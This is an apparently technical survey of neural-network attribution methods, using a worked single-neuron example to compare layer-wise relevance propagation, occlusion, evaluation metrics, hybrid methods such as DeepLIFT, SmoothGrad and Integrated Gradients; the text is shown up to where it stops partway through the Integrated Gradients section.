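# Hybrid attribution methods: combining backpropagated relevance with perturbation tests

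## Backpropagated relevance and perturbation effects

An attribution method explains one output of a neural network. Given the network and a single input, such as a photograph or a sentence, it returns a list of scores, called the attribution, for how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. Some methods score the network's internal components instead. An image's attribution has the same shape as the image, and researchers usually draw it as a heatmap, or attribution map, with red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that lower it.

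Hybrid attribution methods compute their scores from two kinds of evidence. One is a signal that runs backward through the network, from the output to the input. The other is how much the output changes when the network is run again on an altered input. Each kind of evidence also has its own family of methods that use it alone.

Attribution methods explain a single output number, which in a classifier is usually the score of one class. Engineers use them to see what a prediction depends on. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give the example of medical images, which often contain artefacts unrelated to the disease. A model trained on few examples may learn to diagnose from these artefacts, and an attribution map can expose this before the model is used in a clinic. It is hard to tell whether the map is right, though, because there are no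 known correct scores to compare it with. Producing them would require already knowing how the network arrives at its answer.

A single neuron is enough to show how the two kinds of evidence come apart. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

at the input $x = (2, 1, 2)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The sum here is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the output is 1. Two inputs push the neuron up and the third holds it down, and an attribution has to put a number on each.

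### The backward signal

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that computes, in one sweep from output to input, how fast the output changes with each input. These rates are the partial derivatives of the output, and together they form its gradient. The gradient is cheap, but a rate of change is not yet a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. Fund A returns 1.05 times the money in it and fund B returns 10 times. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into B. But an investor who put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B owes 105,000 dollars of the final capital to A and only 10,000 to B. Those amounts are the derivatives multiplied by the inputs, and the attribution method that does this multiplication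 is gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the three-input neuron the gradient at $x$ is (1, 1, −1), and gradient × input gives (2, 1, −2).

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also works backward from output to input, but it propagates shares of the output instead of derivatives. A forward pass first records the activation of every neuron. LRP then sets the output neuron's relevance equal to its value. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, one layer at a time, and a neuron that feeds several others receives the sum of its shares. The procedure stops at the input features, whose relevance is the attribution.

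How to divide the relevance is a matter of choice, and each choice is a propagation rule. Write $a_j$ for the activation of a lower neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the amount that $j$ adds to the input of $k$. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these amounts:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k .$$

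In the three-input neuron, the amounts are 2, 1 and −2. Their sum and the relevance to divide are both 1, so LRP-0 gives (2, 1, −2).

When positive and negative amounts nearly cancel, the denominator of LRP-0 comes close to zero and the shares can become enormous. LRP-ε adds a small constant with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}\big)}\, R_k .$$

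Besides preventing division by zero, the constant dampens weak and noisy contributions, as Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, point out. LRP-γ favours positive contributions by enlarging the positive weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^{+})}\, R_k ,$$

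where $w_{jk}^{+}$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows the negative shares fade out. LRP-αβ treats the positive amounts $z_{jk}^{+}$ and the negative amounts $z_{jk}^{-}$ separately and then mixes the results:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^{+}} + \beta\, \frac{z_{jk}^{-}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^{-}} \right) R_k , \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1 .$$

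Because α and β must sum to 1, β is negative whenever α exceeds 1. For the three-input neuron the rules give these scores:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |

All rows but one sum to the neuron's output. The property behind this is conservation: the relevance in each layer has the same total as the relevance in the layer above,

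$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x) .$$

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compare conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because the relevance that flows into a neuron also flows out. Conservation puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a relevance of 0.5 means half a point of the output. Raw gradients can't be read this way. Conservation is exact only if the network has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to their sums, because a bias takes a share of the relevance that no input receives. LRP-ε also loses some relevance, which at ε = 0.25 amounts to a fifth of the neuron's output.

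Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. In the table, the relevance assigned to $x_1$ ranges from 0.67 to 2 for the same neuron and input. LRP users often assign different rules to different layers of a network, an arrangement called a composite. Perturbation tests are one way to choose among candidate composites.

LRP-0 and gradient × input agree on the neuron because of a general result. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε, with negligible ε, is equivalent to gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The proof rewrites LRP as backpropagation in which the ratio of output to input replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, the same as the derivative. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero, the ratio grows very large near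 zero, and the scores concentrate on a few features.

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 therefore shares the gradient's weaknesses, which are serious in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and tracked the output for "barbell". The gradient fluctuated far more than the prediction did. This is called gradient shattering, and it gets worse with depth. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ depart from the gradient and give steadier maps, but have the drawback that the choice of parameters is less constrained.

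### Removing a feature

Perturbation methods obtain their scores by experiment. The perturbation effect of a feature is the change in the output when the experimenter removes it. A trained network has a fixed set of inputs, however, and cannot run with one of them empty. Something has to stand in for the missing value, and that stand-in is the baseline. Occlusion removes the features one at a time and uses the effects themselves as scores:

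$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = b_i]}) ,$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline for feature $i$ and all other features keep their values. In image work the removed unit is often a whole patch. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who applied the technique to image classifiers in 2014, slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position.

With zero as the baseline, removing $x_1$ from the three-input neuron makes the sum 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output drops by 1. Without $x_2$, the sum is exactly 0 and the output again drops by 1. Without $x_3$, the sum is 3, so the output rises by 2 and the effect is −2. Occlusion therefore gives scores of (1, 1, −2), which sum to 0 although the output is 1.

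LRP-0 and occlusion agree on $x_2$ and $x_3$, but LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and occlusion gives it 1. They differ because of the kink in the ReLU. As $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1, the output falls by the same amount. The sum is then zero and the neuron switches off, so lowering $x_1$ further to 0 changes nothing. Gradient × input extends the starting slope over the whole distance and predicts a drop of 2, to an output of −1 that the neuron cannot produce. Ancona and colleagues show that, with a zero baseline, the occlusion score equals the input times the *average* derivative as that one feature moves between zero and its actual value. For $x_1$ the derivative is 1 over half the distance and 0 over the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For $x_2$ and $x_3$ the neuron stays active all the way, so the average derivative equals the local slope.

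The baseline matters as much as the kink. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zero, the mean of the data, a sample from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Zero is the most common. Ancona and colleagues defend it as roughly neutral because networks often give outputs near zero for an all-zero input, but they still call the choice arbitrary. In a photograph, zero may be black, and black pixels can be evidence, so painting a dark pupil black does not remove it.

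The same thing happens in the neuron if the baseline is 1 for every feature. Occlusion then gives (1, 0, −1). The score of $x_2$ becomes 0 because its actual value equals the baseline, even though neither the neuron nor the input has changed.

A perturbation test also requires choosing how many features to remove together. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of several sizes and found that the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. The neuron has only seven possible removals, few enough to list with the effects that the two attributions predict. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores.

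| Removed | Measured effect | Sum of LRP-0 scores | Sum of occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, as it must, but is wrong about three of the larger removals. LRP-0 is wrong about removing $x_1$ and the pair $x_1, x_2$, but right about the rest, including the removal of all three features. No list of three scores can fit the whole column, because one score per feature can't represent interactions between features. To match the single removals, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would each need a score of 1, but to match their joint removal, the two scores would have to sum to 1. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that a group of methods including gradient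 × input, LRP-ε and occlusion predicts the effect of every possible removal if and only if the model behaves linearly.

### Measures of an attribution

If no attribution can fit every removal, we need to know how large a given attribution's errors are and which removals produce them. Three standard measures compare attribution scores with perturbation effects, and a fourth assesses the stability of the scores. These measures can be applied to attributions from any method, and several hybrid methods also use them as optimisation targets.

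**Pixel flipping** uses only the order of the scores. It removes the features from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall fast. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, condense the curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

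$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of steps. They average the result over a set of images, and a larger AOPC is better. In their experiments each step replaced a region of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, and 100 steps altered 15.7% of the image. On all three of their image collections, LRP maps scored higher than maps of the plain gradient's size and maps from deconvolution, an older backward method. On one collection the gradient maps did worse than removing regions in random order.

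For the three-input neuron, the LRP-0 order removes $x_1$ first, and the output drops to 0 and stays there. The AOPC is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Occlusion ties $x_1$ with $x_2$, and breaking the tie either way also gives 0.75. Pixel flipping does not detect that LRP-0 overstates $x_1$, because the overstatement does not make the ranking worse.

**Infidelity** does look at the size of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the mean squared gap between predicted and measured effects:

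$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[ \big( I^{\top}\phi - ( f(x) - f(x - I) ) \big)^2 \Big] .$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution, $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input, and $I^{\top}\phi$ is the effect that the attribution predicts. Lower infidelity is better. The product $I^{\top}\phi$ requires scores that are rates, like the gradient. Scores from methods such as LRP and occlusion already include the value of the input, so for them the predicted effect of removing features is the sum of those features' scores.

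The user chooses the distribution of $I$, and this choice can change which method has lower infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity when $I$ removes one feature at a time. For the neuron, occlusion then scores 0 and LRP-0 scores 1/3. If the only perturbation is the removal of all three features, LRP-0 scores 0 and occlusion scores 1. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing random squares, because deleting scattered pixels destroys little information while their neighbours remain.

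**Faithfulness correlation** drops the demand that predictions have the right size. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a number of features, draw random subsets $S$ of that size and compute

$$\mathrm{corr}_S \left( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i ,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = b_S]}) \right) ,$$

the correlation between the summed scores of the removed features and the measured change in output. A value of 1 is perfect. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, whereas infidelity would soar.

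On the neuron's three pairs of features, correlation favours LRP-0 and infidelity favours occlusion. LRP-0 predicts effects of 3, 0 and −1 where the true ones are 1, 0 and −1, which gives a correlation of 0.96 and an infidelity of 4/3. Occlusion predicts 2, −1 and −1, which gives a correlation of 0.87 and an infidelity of 2/3. Such conflicts also arise beyond toy examples. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity and two other removal-based criteria can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

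Subset size also affects the correlation. Ancona and colleagues computed a similar correlation on image and text classifiers, using a hundred random subsets per input and sizes from one feature to about 80% of the features. Occlusion did best when few features were removed, and in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew.

**Average sensitivity** concerns stability. Two nearly identical inputs with the same output ought to have nearly identical explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues measure the departure from this as the average distance between the attribution at $x$ and the attributions at points $z$ near it:

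$$\mu_A(x) = \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(\phi(x), \phi(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz .$$

$D$ is a distance between attributions, $P_x$ is a probability distribution centred on $x$, and $\mathcal{N}_r$ contains the data points within a radius $r$ of $x$ for which the model gives the same output. A common estimate replaces the data points with copies of $x$ that have small random changes. Yeh and colleagues use a stricter related measure, max-sensitivity, which takes the largest change in the attribution instead of the average.

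Low sensitivity is useful only if the attribution is also somewhat faithful. Yeh and colleagues note that an attribution method that returned the same scores for every input would have zero sensitivity but explain nothing.

The neuron illustrates where instability comes from. At (1.01, 1, 2) it is barely active, with an output of 0.01, and its LRP-0 scores are (1.01, 1, −2). Lowering $x_1$ by 0.02 switches the neuron off. The output changes by only 0.01, but all three LRP-0 scores become zero. The occlusion scores barely change, from (0.01, 0.01, −2) to (0, 0, −1.99), because they are differences between outputs and the output has no jumps.

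### Costs and gaps

The main advantage of backpropagated relevance is speed, because one forward and one backward pass score every feature, however many there are. Samek and colleagues (2020) measured 204.1 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16 on a graphics processor, compared with 2.4 for occlusion. For ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, the rates were 188.7 and 4.0. An LRP explanation took about three times as long as a single forward pass.

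But a backward pass never runs the network on a changed input. Its scores are computed from one forward pass, so they would not reveal that the neuron stops responding halfway through the removal of $x_1$. More generally, Ancona and colleagues note that it is hard to relate the result of a backpropagation method directly to any variation of the output. Backpropagation methods also need access to the model's internals, and LRP in particular is designed for a regular sequence of layers, with a suitable rule for each.

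Occlusion needs only a model's predictions, so it works on models without derivatives and on models behind online services that return nothing else. It measures how much the output actually changes when baseline values replace a group of features. The result holds for the chosen baseline and group, and may not carry over to others. There is also some doubt about what a network's response to an image with grey squares shows, since the network may never have seen such images in training.

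Perturbation tests can also require too many forward passes. VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so removing each pixel separately would require 50,176 passes for one explanation. Occlusion therefore usually removes patches, which gives a coarser map. More elaborate ways of filling in the missing pixels can take hours per image. Removing features one at a time also doesn't measure their interactions. Testing every combination takes seven removals for the three-input neuron but would take $2^{50176} - 1$ for a VGG-16 image, so any perturbation method can test only a tiny sample of them.

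## What makes an attribution method a hybrid

An attribution method is a hybrid if its final scores depend on both a backward pass and the model's behaviour on altered inputs or activations.

Comparing two neurons can help test whether a method depends on altered inputs. Removing the ReLU from the three-input neuron $f$ gives $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_3$. At $x = (2, 1, 2)$, $f$ and $g$ have the same output and gradient, so gradient × input and LRP-0 give (2, 1, −2) for both. Occlusion gives (1, 1, −2) for $f$ but (2, 1, −2) for $g$, because $g$ keeps falling when $x_1$ drops below 1. A method that can never give different scores to two such models makes no use of altered inputs.

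Whether a method is a hybrid depends on how it computes its scores, even if another formula would give the same scores. Ancona and colleagues rewrote the occlusion score as the input times an average derivative, but occlusion is not a hybrid because computing the score takes only forward passes.

### Families in the literature

Researchers have no agreed definition of a hybrid. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) uses a broad one. It lists methods that perturb the input, backpropagate or visualise intermediate layers, and then techniques that combine these approaches, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and XRAI, which adds up attributions within regions of an image.

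Islam, Jahin and colleagues (2024) have a much narrower idea of a hybrid in *A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI*. They propose Perturbation-Gradient Consensus Attribution (PGCA), which merges a grid of perturbation effects with a gradient-based map, and state that no earlier method systematically combined the two paradigms. By the criterion used here, that claim is too strong, since SmoothGrad and the first masks found by gradient descent date from 2017. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) instead uses "hybrid explainer" to mean a weighted vote among 17 attribution methods.

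Most taxonomies have no hybrid class at all, including those from 2026. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) divides methods by the access they need: gradient-based methods use the model's internals, while perturbation-based methods need only inputs and outputs. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, separate gradients from rule-based backpropagation such as LRP, which makes three families. Sarpong and Commey have four, built around Shapley values, paths, gradients and backpropagation rules, and perturbations. (The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.)

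Slightly older schemes group attribution methods differently. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds an activation-based family, whose methods weight the activation maps inside an image classifier. Deng, Pei and colleagues (*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) group methods into seven families by their formulas.

These schemes place closely related hybrids in different categories. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP all average gradients taken at altered inputs, yet Sarpong and Commey class them under gradients, paths and Shapley values respectively. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar split for methods applied to a model's internal components. It classes direct interventions on components as perturbation methods,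 but attribution patching, a fast estimate of such interventions, as a gradient method. These groupings suit their purposes, but they don't record whether a method also uses the other signal.

### Where the two signals meet

Sorting hybrids by the point at which the signals meet keeps related methods together.

| Meeting point | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the backward pass | The method runs backward passes at altered inputs and averages them | SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
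| Search for a perturbation | Gradients steer the search for a mask that changes the output | Optimised masks |
| Propagation rules | Perturbation tests choose the rules of the backward pass | LRP tuned by pixel flipping |
| Finished maps | Perturbation results weight or correct completed attribution maps | The 17-method explainer, PGCA |
| Estimate of an effect | A backward pass predicts the result of a perturbation | Attribution patching |

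Where a method combines backpropagation with perturbation affects what its scores mean. SmoothGrad returns averaged gradients. An optimised mask specifies how much of each feature to remove or keep. Tuned LRP returns shares of the output, as ordinary LRP does. Attribution patching predicts the effect of replacing an activation, so an experimenter can make the replacement and check the prediction.

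It also affects when the perturbations have to run. An optimised mask requires a new search for every image, whereas LRP rules chosen on a sample of images can stay fixed, so each new explanation takes only one forward and one backward pass.

Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between an activation's values on the original input and on another input. It is a hybrid because the second value comes from running the model on the other input. Gradient × input has much the same form, with zero as the replacement value, but it is not a hybrid because the user supplies the zero and the model never runs on an altered input.

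Some methods fit more than one row. Kapishnikov and colleagues modify Integrated Gradients so that the gradients also determine which inputs are altered. Their method starts from the baseline and, at each step, moves only the pixels with the smallest derivatives, typically a tenth of them, towards their values in the real image. It then computes the scores from the gradients along this path.

### Borderline cases

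Running a pixel-flipping test on an LRP map does not make LRP a hybrid, because the test evaluates the scores without changing them. In the neuron example, the LRP-0 scores are (2, 1, −2) for both $f$ and $g$, even though their AOPC is 0.75 for $f$ and 1.5 for $g$.

Using perturbation tests to choose the propagation rule makes the whole procedure a hybrid, even if its last step is ordinary LRP, because the scores then depend on what happens when features are missing. Suppose an engineer computes all five LRP attributions tabulated earlier for the neuron and keeps the one with the lowest infidelity on single-feature removals. For $f$, that is LRP-ε, with an infidelity of 0.19 against 0.33 for LRP-0, and the attribution is (1.6, 0.8, −1.6). For $g$, it is LRP-0, which predicts the effect of every removal exactly, and the attribution is (2, 1, −2).

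**DeepLIFT** is closer to the line. It propagates differences from a reference input instead of the activations themselves. As Ancona and colleagues describe it, a forward pass on the reference first records every neuron's activation there. The backward sweep then starts from $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the reference, and shares it out in proportion to how much each weighted input has changed:

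$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk} - \bar{z}_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} \left( z_{j'k} - \bar{z}_{j'k} \right)}\, R_k ,$$

with $\bar{z}_{jk}$ for the weighted input under the reference. This is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

If the reference for the neuron is (0, 0, 2), the sum there is −2 and the output is 0. Moving from the reference to $x$ raises the sum by 3 but the output by only 1. DeepLIFT divides this increase of 1 in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0, which gives (0.67, 0.33, 0). The output of $g$ rises by the full 3, so DeepLIFT gives (2, 1, 0) for $g$. DeepLIFT therefore meets the criterion, with a single altered input.

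Running the network on the reference adds nothing to DeepLIFT when the reference is all zeros and the network uses ReLUs without bias terms. Every reference activation is then zero, and Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT gives the same scores as LRP-ε. They also found that DeepLIFT is usually a good one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients, but fails in recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

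Score-CAM is not a hybrid because it uses no gradients or backward pass. It takes the activation maps of a late layer in an image classifier, enlarges each to the size of the image and uses it as a soft mask. The class score on the masked image determines the map's weight, and the weighted sum of the maps is the attribution. This takes one forward pass per map. Sarpong and Commey still list Score-CAM in their gradient and backpropagation family, because they put all class activation mapping (CAM) methods there and describe the whole group as gradient-based. Grad-CAM, another member, weights each map by its average gradient and doesn't perturb anything, so it isn't a hybrid either. The activation-based family in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) fits both methods, since its weights may come from gradients or from estimates of each map's importance to the class score.

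Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou perturb weights instead of inputs. To score a feature, they reset its first-layer weights to their values before training and record the change in output. Their method also needs access to the model's internals but no backward pass, so it is a perturbation method.

Averaging several maps does not by itself produce a hybrid. The mean of the LRP-0 and LRP-γ scores for the neuron is (1.5, 0.75, −1.25), and it would be the same for $g$, because neither map depends on altered inputs. The weights in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* do depend on altered inputs, because they come from an ablation test that removes features according to each map and records the result.

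### The Taylor-term objection

A more basic objection is that the two families were never separate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) began to connect their theories. Zhang and colleagues report that later work showed that eight methods, including occlusion, gradient × input and SmoothGrad, all approximate the model near the input with a simpler model. The methods differ only in what counts as near and how they measure the error.

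Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, go furthest. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at one point, here the baseline $b$. Some terms involve a single feature, and their sum for feature $i$ is its independent effect $\psi(i)$. Other terms involve several features, and their sum for a set $S$ is the interaction effect $J(S)$. Together they make up the output:

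$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S) .$$

An attribution method, on this view, is a way of sharing out these effects:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, \psi(j) + \sum_{|S| > 1} w_{i,S}\, J(S) ,$$

and the methods differ in their weights $w$.

A ReLU has a kink and therefore no Taylor expansion there, but the effects can still be computed for the neuron. Deng, Zou and colleagues proved that $J(S)$ equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which needs only outputs on masked inputs:

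$$J(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} f(x_T) ,$$

where $x_T$ keeps the features in $T$ and sets the rest to the baseline. With a zero baseline, the neuron's effects and the amounts that two methods give to each feature involved are:

| Features involved | Effect | Occlusion, to each | Shapley value, to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
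| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

$x_3$ has no effect alone because the output is already zero and cannot go lower. It affects the output only by cancelling the other two inputs. Adding up each feature's rows gives (1, 1, −2) for occlusion, as before, and (1.33, 0.83, −1.17) for the Shapley value. Occlusion counts every interaction in full for each feature involved, so its scores sum to 0 instead of 1. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among those features, and its scores sum to 1.

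The theorems link methods from different families. DeepLIFT has the same weights as Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP, a backpropagation method, has the same weights as the Shapley value. The common formula also reveals faults. For example, LRP-αβ can credit a feature with part of an interaction that doesn't involve it.

But the unification is looser than "the same Taylor terms" suggests. For gradient × input, the proof first replaces the network with a linear function whose slopes are the gradient at $x$. For the neuron, that function is $g$, so the method shares out the Taylor terms of $g$, not those of $f$. The theorems for most backpropagation rules cover one layer at a time, and the experiments did not test these rules. The experiments tested seven methods on quadratic functions and a small sigmoid network, where the formulas, cut off after second-order terms, matched the real scores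 to within 2.7%. The fourteen methods do not include SmoothGrad, optimised masks or weighted combinations of maps.

Even a complete unification would leave practical differences between the families. Deng, Pei and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Taylor paper, keep their seven families while describing the mathematical links between them. One practical difference is the amount of computation. An exact Shapley value for $d$ features takes up to $2^d$ forward passes, while Deep SHAP takes about one forward and one backward pass. A hybrid can take as much computation as a perturbation method. On a grid of $G \times G$ cells, for example, PGCA needs $2G^2 + 1$ forward passes in addition to its gradient computation.

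Every hybrid needs a backward pass, which requires access to the model's internals, so none can explain a model behind an online service that returns only predictions. Kapishnikov and colleagues group optimised masks with black-box methods, but optimising a mask by gradient descent requires the model's derivatives.

The families also fail on different inputs. A backward pass can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where gradient × input gives a score of 0.03 although setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.99. A perturbation test measures the full drop, but it may require running the network on inputs unlike its training data. For example, if two features are always equal in the training data, removing one creates a combination absent from that data. Integrated Gradients, a hybrid, recovers the full 0.99, but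 the altered inputs on its path can be just as unlike the training data.

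## Averaging backward passes over altered inputs

The simplest hybrid alters the input many times, runs a backward pass on each altered copy and averages the results. Write $\tilde{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{x}^{(n)}$ for the copies. The average gradient is then

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})}{\partial x_i} .$$

Some methods return this average unchanged. Others multiply it by the feature's distance from a baseline, which turns a rate into a contribution. All the backward passes in the average use the same method, whereas aggregation combines finished maps, often from different methods.

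Each method alters the input differently, depending on the problem it is meant to fix. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input so that averaging smooths out noisy gradients. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline to the input because a feature's effect may have levelled off at the input. Expected gradients draws many baselines because the choice of a single one is arbitrary.

### SmoothGrad

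Gradient maps often highlight scattered pixels with no visible connection to the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this scatter arises because the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to matter, though they conceded that it might reflect what the network relies on. They gradually altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed sharply, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

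Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every pixel, compute the gradient on the noisy copy, repeat this with fresh noise and average:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f\big(x + \epsilon^{(k)}\big) , \qquad \epsilon^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

The user sets the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$. Smilkov and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the image's range of pixel values usually worked well, and that the maps changed little with more than 50 copies.

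The three-input neuron shows the effect near its kink. At (1.01, 1, 2) its gradient is (1, 1, −1), and lowering $x_1$ by 0.02 makes the gradient zero. With noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ on each input, the neuron is active on about 51% of the noisy copies before this change and 49% after it. The averaged gradient therefore moves only from (0.51, 0.51, −0.51) to (0.49, 0.49, −0.49).

The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They did not measure faithfulness, and a smoother map would look better whether or not the lost detail affected the network's output.

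It is also unclear why the method works. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) observed in *NoiseGrad* that the recommended noise is strong enough to push images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and that it lowers accuracy significantly. They suggest that SmoothGrad averages out small fluctuations in the gradient and also collects gradients from the steep region around that boundary. If so, its scores partly describe the network's behaviour on images that it classifies differently from the original.

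Noise can push pixels beyond the permitted range, so some noisy copies are not valid images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to such copies, and puts the proportion as high as 12.62%.

### Integrated Gradients

Adding noise to the input does not help with a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with baseline 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ would also return practically zero, because a noisy copy would have to fall more than five standard deviations below $x = 2$ to land on the slope.

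Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum. It places $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, runs a backward pass at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by $x_i - b_i$:

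$$R_i \approx (x_i - b_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

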